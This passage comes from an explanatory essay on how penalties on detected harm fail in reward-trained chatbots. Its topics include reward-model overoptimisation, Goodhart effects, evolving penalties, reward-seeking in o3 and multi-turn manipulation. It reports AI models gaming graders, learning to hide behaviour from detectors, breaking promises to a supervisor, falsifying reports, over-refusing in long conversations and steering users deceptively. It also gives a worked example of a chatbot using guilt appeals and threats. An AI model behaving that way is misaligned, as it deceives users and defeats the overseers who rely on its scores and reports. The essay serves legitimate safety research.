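where "extra" means compared with the plain answer. The threat needs a weight above 4/6 = 0.67 and the guilt appeal one above 3/1 = 3, while the warning survives only if λ is below 1/2 = 0.5. No number is both above 3 and below 0.5.

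The harmful reply with the most extra reward per unit of detected harm sets the lower limit on λ. If the judge detected harm of only 0.1 in the guilt appeal, λ would have to be above 30, and if it detected none, no weight would be enough. As with Bob's conspiracy videos, a larger task reward also requires a larger weight, so a company can't safely copy a weight from one product to another. The adaptive weight in Safe RLHF doesn't remove the problem, because it responds only to detected harm.

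The designer can't calculate these limits in advance unless she knows which harmful replies training will find. She can train several versions with different weights, but then she needs a measure other than d to choose between them.

### More optimisation against the same mistake

The harm from a blind spot also depends on how extensively the system searches for a high-scoring reply. Suppose the chatbot writes a guilt appeal in 1 draft out of 100 and a plain answer in the others, and λ is 1. If it sends the best-scoring of 4 drafts, customers receive a guilt appeal 4 per cent of the time. The figure rises to 63 per cent with 100 drafts and 99 per cent with 500. The judge's error is the same in each case, but a larger set of drafts is more likely to contain a guilt appeal.

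Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect on rewards in general. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained other reward models on those labels, then optimised a language model against them. The score from the trained reward models kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and later fell. When the language model chose the best of many drafts, its gain in gold score followed

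gain = x · (α − βx)

where x measures how far its answers had moved from those of the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at x = α/2β. At twice that distance it is zero, so the optimised model is no better than the original.

More training data for the reward model reduced the problem. The experiment compares models with one another, so it doesn't show how quickly people would be harmed.

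Purely random errors need not cause such a fall. If the errors are independent of quality and follow a normal distribution with the same variance, about half of each apparent gain is real, and further optimisation still helps a little. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this "regressional" Goodhart. It distinguishes three other mechanisms:

- **Extremal:** Optimisation leads to unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal.
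- **Causal:** Changing the measure doesn't change the goal, because the two were only correlated.
- **Adversarial:** Another agent exploits the measure for its own ends.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that very large errors can matter more than frequent small ones. If such large errors are common enough compared with very large true successes, true outcomes can get worse as scores rise among the highest-scoring options. Testing a judge on ordinary replies may miss this, because the damage appears only among the replies that optimisation selects.

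The effect of optimisation also depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Reward hacking, or raising the score without serving its purpose, occurs when optimisation increasingly exploits the bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers.

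For example, one judge misses a random half of all guilt appeals and correctly scores the rest at 5. At λ = 2, a guilt appeal's net score averages 8 − 2 × 2.5 = 3, less than the plain answer's 5, so training discourages guilt appeals. Another judge catches nine out of ten kinds of guilt appeal but always misses the tenth, which keeps a net score of 8 whatever the value of λ. This judge may be far more accurate, but training can still reinforce the kind it misses.

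According to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), training a model against a detector can teach it to hide the targeted behaviour instead of stopping it. In the same experiments, simulated detectors with lower accuracy but uncorrelated errors gave better results than the real ones.

### Penalties that change during training

If training keeps finding new blind spots, the designer can keep adding penalties. In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, described a way to automate this, called Dynalize. It runs alongside ordinary training:

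1. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies and their reward scores.
2. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes a penalty for at most one new habit.
3. A smaller judge model checks every reply against all the active penalties.
4. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled replies triggers it any more.

The training score is the reward minus 0.5 for each penalty that the reply triggers. One penalty cancels the advantage of a reply that the reward model predicts people will prefer 62 per cent of the time. Training can still favour a habit with a larger advantage if it triggers only one penalty.

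Baldo and colleagues tested the method on a model that acts as a counsellor. Its reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. They evaluated the counsellor on a separate benchmark, MindEval, in which it talked to 50 simulated patients and another model rated the conversations from 1 to 6.

| Training | Best MindEval score | MindEval score late in training | Reward model's score late in training |
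|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |

The model trained without penalties got higher scores from the reward model but did worse on the benchmark. The same language model wrote the penalties and rated the conversations, which could have favoured the method, but two other judges also preferred the counsellor trained with penalties.

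Most of the 20 penalties concern style. Without the penalties, about 60 per cent of replies ended up beginning with "Okay", a habit that is tiresome only when repeated constantly. The penalty closest to harmful influence applies when the counsellor tells patients what they have realised before they have agreed, and none concerns threats. The experiment therefore shows that a model can find habits that a reward model encourages, but not that it would detect coercion.

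Some of the new penalties may suppress good practice. One applies to phrases such as "tell me if this misses the mark", and another to offering the patient a choice between two ways forward. Both can give a patient room to disagree. The benchmark's rating of the therapeutic relationship still rose, from 3.51 with training on the reward model alone to 3.79, so any damage was too small to show there.

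Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 examples of the habits they had found to its roughly 30,000 original examples, then starting again. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and the penalties that Dynalize wrote in this run mostly described different habits. The reward model evidently still had enough other flaws for training to exploit.

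The method can react only to behaviour that has already appeared, and it accepts a penalty only if the evidence comes from at least 2 of the 16 prompts in a sample. If one reply in 1,000 contained a threat, spread evenly over the prompts, the chance that any of the 40 samples from a training run would meet that condition is only about 2 per cent. A chatbot that manipulates a small group of susceptible users could easily escape notice. To catch rare harm, a designer would have to select suspicious conversations for the sample instead of drawing it at random.

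Other projects change the criteria before or during training. *EvoRS* (2026) describes a writing model whose stories earned high rewards despite stray placeholders and word-count tags. The system added a penalty at step 15 of training and adjusted it at step 20. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains on a different random subset of the criteria at each step, so the model never has a fixed target. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training. These changes make it harder to exploit any one criterion, but the model still receives no penalty for a harm that none of the criteria describes.

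### Models that act on what the grader rewards

A model can also learn about the grader, the process that scores its outputs, and adapt to it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

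The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In a later test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a programming task. The table gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise.

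| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader, whereas a model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern, with more broken promises in the last column. A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for an increase comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in other ways.

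Rewarding a model for exploiting loopholes may strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained an open OpenAI model to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 86 percentage points on a measure of how far its coding style followed the grader's supposed preferences, compared with 33 for the original. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the score rose only from 2 to 15.

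A penalty on threats could therefore teach a reward-seeking model to predict when threats will reduce its reward, without training it to avoid threats altogether. Suppose the insurer's chatbot predicts that it will receive a score for every renewal but that the harm judge will check only half of its replies. With λ = 4, the guilt appeal's predicted score is 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 6, above the plain answer's 5. If the chatbot predicted that the judge would check every reply, the guilt appeal's predicted score would be 4, below the plain answer's.

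Reward-seeking is hard to correct through further training, because a reward-seeking model and one that shares its developer's aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the research, warns that training against misbehaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what earns reward. The paper presents this as a risk and does not show that it happens with a penalty on harmful influence.

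### Harm that no single message shows

Even an accurate judge can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Suppose it ignores any message with a harm below 1, and the insurer's chatbot sends ten hints about the customer's duty to her children, each with a harm of 0.5. The total harm is 5, but the penalty is 0. A judge could add up the harm over the whole conversation, but small false alarms would add up too. Forty honest messages, each mistakenly scored 0.1, would be penalised as much as one message with a detected harm of 4.

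*HRGuard* (2026) tests whether models help users manipulate people they are close to. It finds that harmful replies often sound polite or caring. The harm comes from timing, personal details, follow-up and the use of memory, so the paper recommends judging full transcripts. Its scenarios are synthetic. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) similarly finds that models that seem robust to a harmful request in a single message do worse when the same aim unfolds over several.

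Judging the whole conversation makes it harder to assign penalties to individual replies. When Baldo and colleagues trained their counsellor on conversations of up to four replies, they applied each penalty once per conversation, however many replies triggered it. Pressuring a patient four times therefore incurred the same penalty as doing so once. The training signal also applied equally to every reply, including any good ones.

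A model that has learned to be suspicious of whole conversations may refuse harmless requests within them. *TRACE* (2026) describes this over-refusal as particularly acute in long exchanges, where a user may ask an innocent question after several suspicious ones. It trains a model to reason about the conversation so far before each answer, and its training data includes harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones.

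Sometimes the harmful purpose doesn't appear in the conversation. In *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice*, Li (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a hidden instruction to steer users towards one of two products, by deception if necessary. In one setup, the model that advised the user saw this instruction. In the other, one model call turned the instruction into a motive, a second removed the deceptive tactics, and a third advised the user without seeing the original instruction. The advice covered 25 invented choices in which each product was better in one respect.

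| What the advising model saw | Recommended the target | Recommended the other product | Made no choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | 14.8% | 30.4% | 54.8% |
| The rewritten aim | 26.0% | 6.4% | 67.6% |

The model leaned against the target product when given the instruction, but towards it when given only the rewritten aim. Most of the difference came from fewer recommendations of the other product. The two arrangements also differed in their prompts and number of steps, so the experiment can't show that the rewriting caused the change. Li tested one model and no human users, and whoever classified the replies may have known which arrangement produced them.

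In one recorded case, the rewritten aim was to recommend a particular language course while disclosing its weakness, and the advising model did both. A judge that read only this answer would find little to penalise, and training the advising model on such verdicts would not remove the purpose behind the advice. Li recommends recording the original and rewritten aims and testing the whole workflow with the target reversed. If the recommendation tends to change with the target for the same user question, the workflow is steering people.

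### Hard limits, weaker optimisation and separate measures

A designer could replace the penalty with a hard limit on detected harm, which no task reward can outweigh. *EvoRS* similarly multiplies the reward by a penalty factor instead of subtracting a penalty, so a factor of 0 cancels any reward. But a limit is only as accurate as the measure it uses. In the insurance example, optimisation selects the guilt appeal under a limit of d ≤ 1 and the plain answer under a limit of 0, and neither limit allows the honest warning.

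Limits on what a system can do are more reliable than a penalty because they don't require a judge to recognise harm. A chatbot with no way to contact a credit agency can't carry out a threat to report someone, though it can still bluff. Manipulating someone through guilt requires no such access, so these limits work better against coercion than against manipulation.

Weaker optimisation reduces the search for blind spots in general. A common way to weaken it is to penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked much like stopping training early and gave no better result at a given distance from the original behaviour. They caution that this may depend on the training settings.

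How far training can safely go depends partly on the data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the data and K is the permitted distance from the original model. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable improvement by only about 41 per cent, provided K also doubles. Their experiments used a model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Comparisons that involve threats are probably a small part of most datasets, so the safe distance for a penalty on threats may be shorter than the total suggests. Weaker optimisation also means that the system learns less of its task, and it doesn't remove manipulation that was common before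 training.

Both early stopping and the choice of λ require a measure that training doesn't use. In the counselling experiment, the reward model's score kept rising, and only the separate benchmark showed the decline. The evolving penalties improved the late result by 0.45 points. Keeping the best version of the model trained without penalties, which takes little effort, would have achieved 0.30 points of that improvement. But a designer who compares many versions on a benchmark also selects for the benchmark's mistakes, so she should keep another measure for the final check.

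A reward-seeking model may also do well on a separate test because it recognises that it is being graded. It would find it harder to use careful wording to score well on outcomes that appear after a conversation. The insurer could ask customers months later whether they were happy with their decision and what they wished they had known. Some might describe the guilt appeal, and others might say that nobody had told them about the floods.
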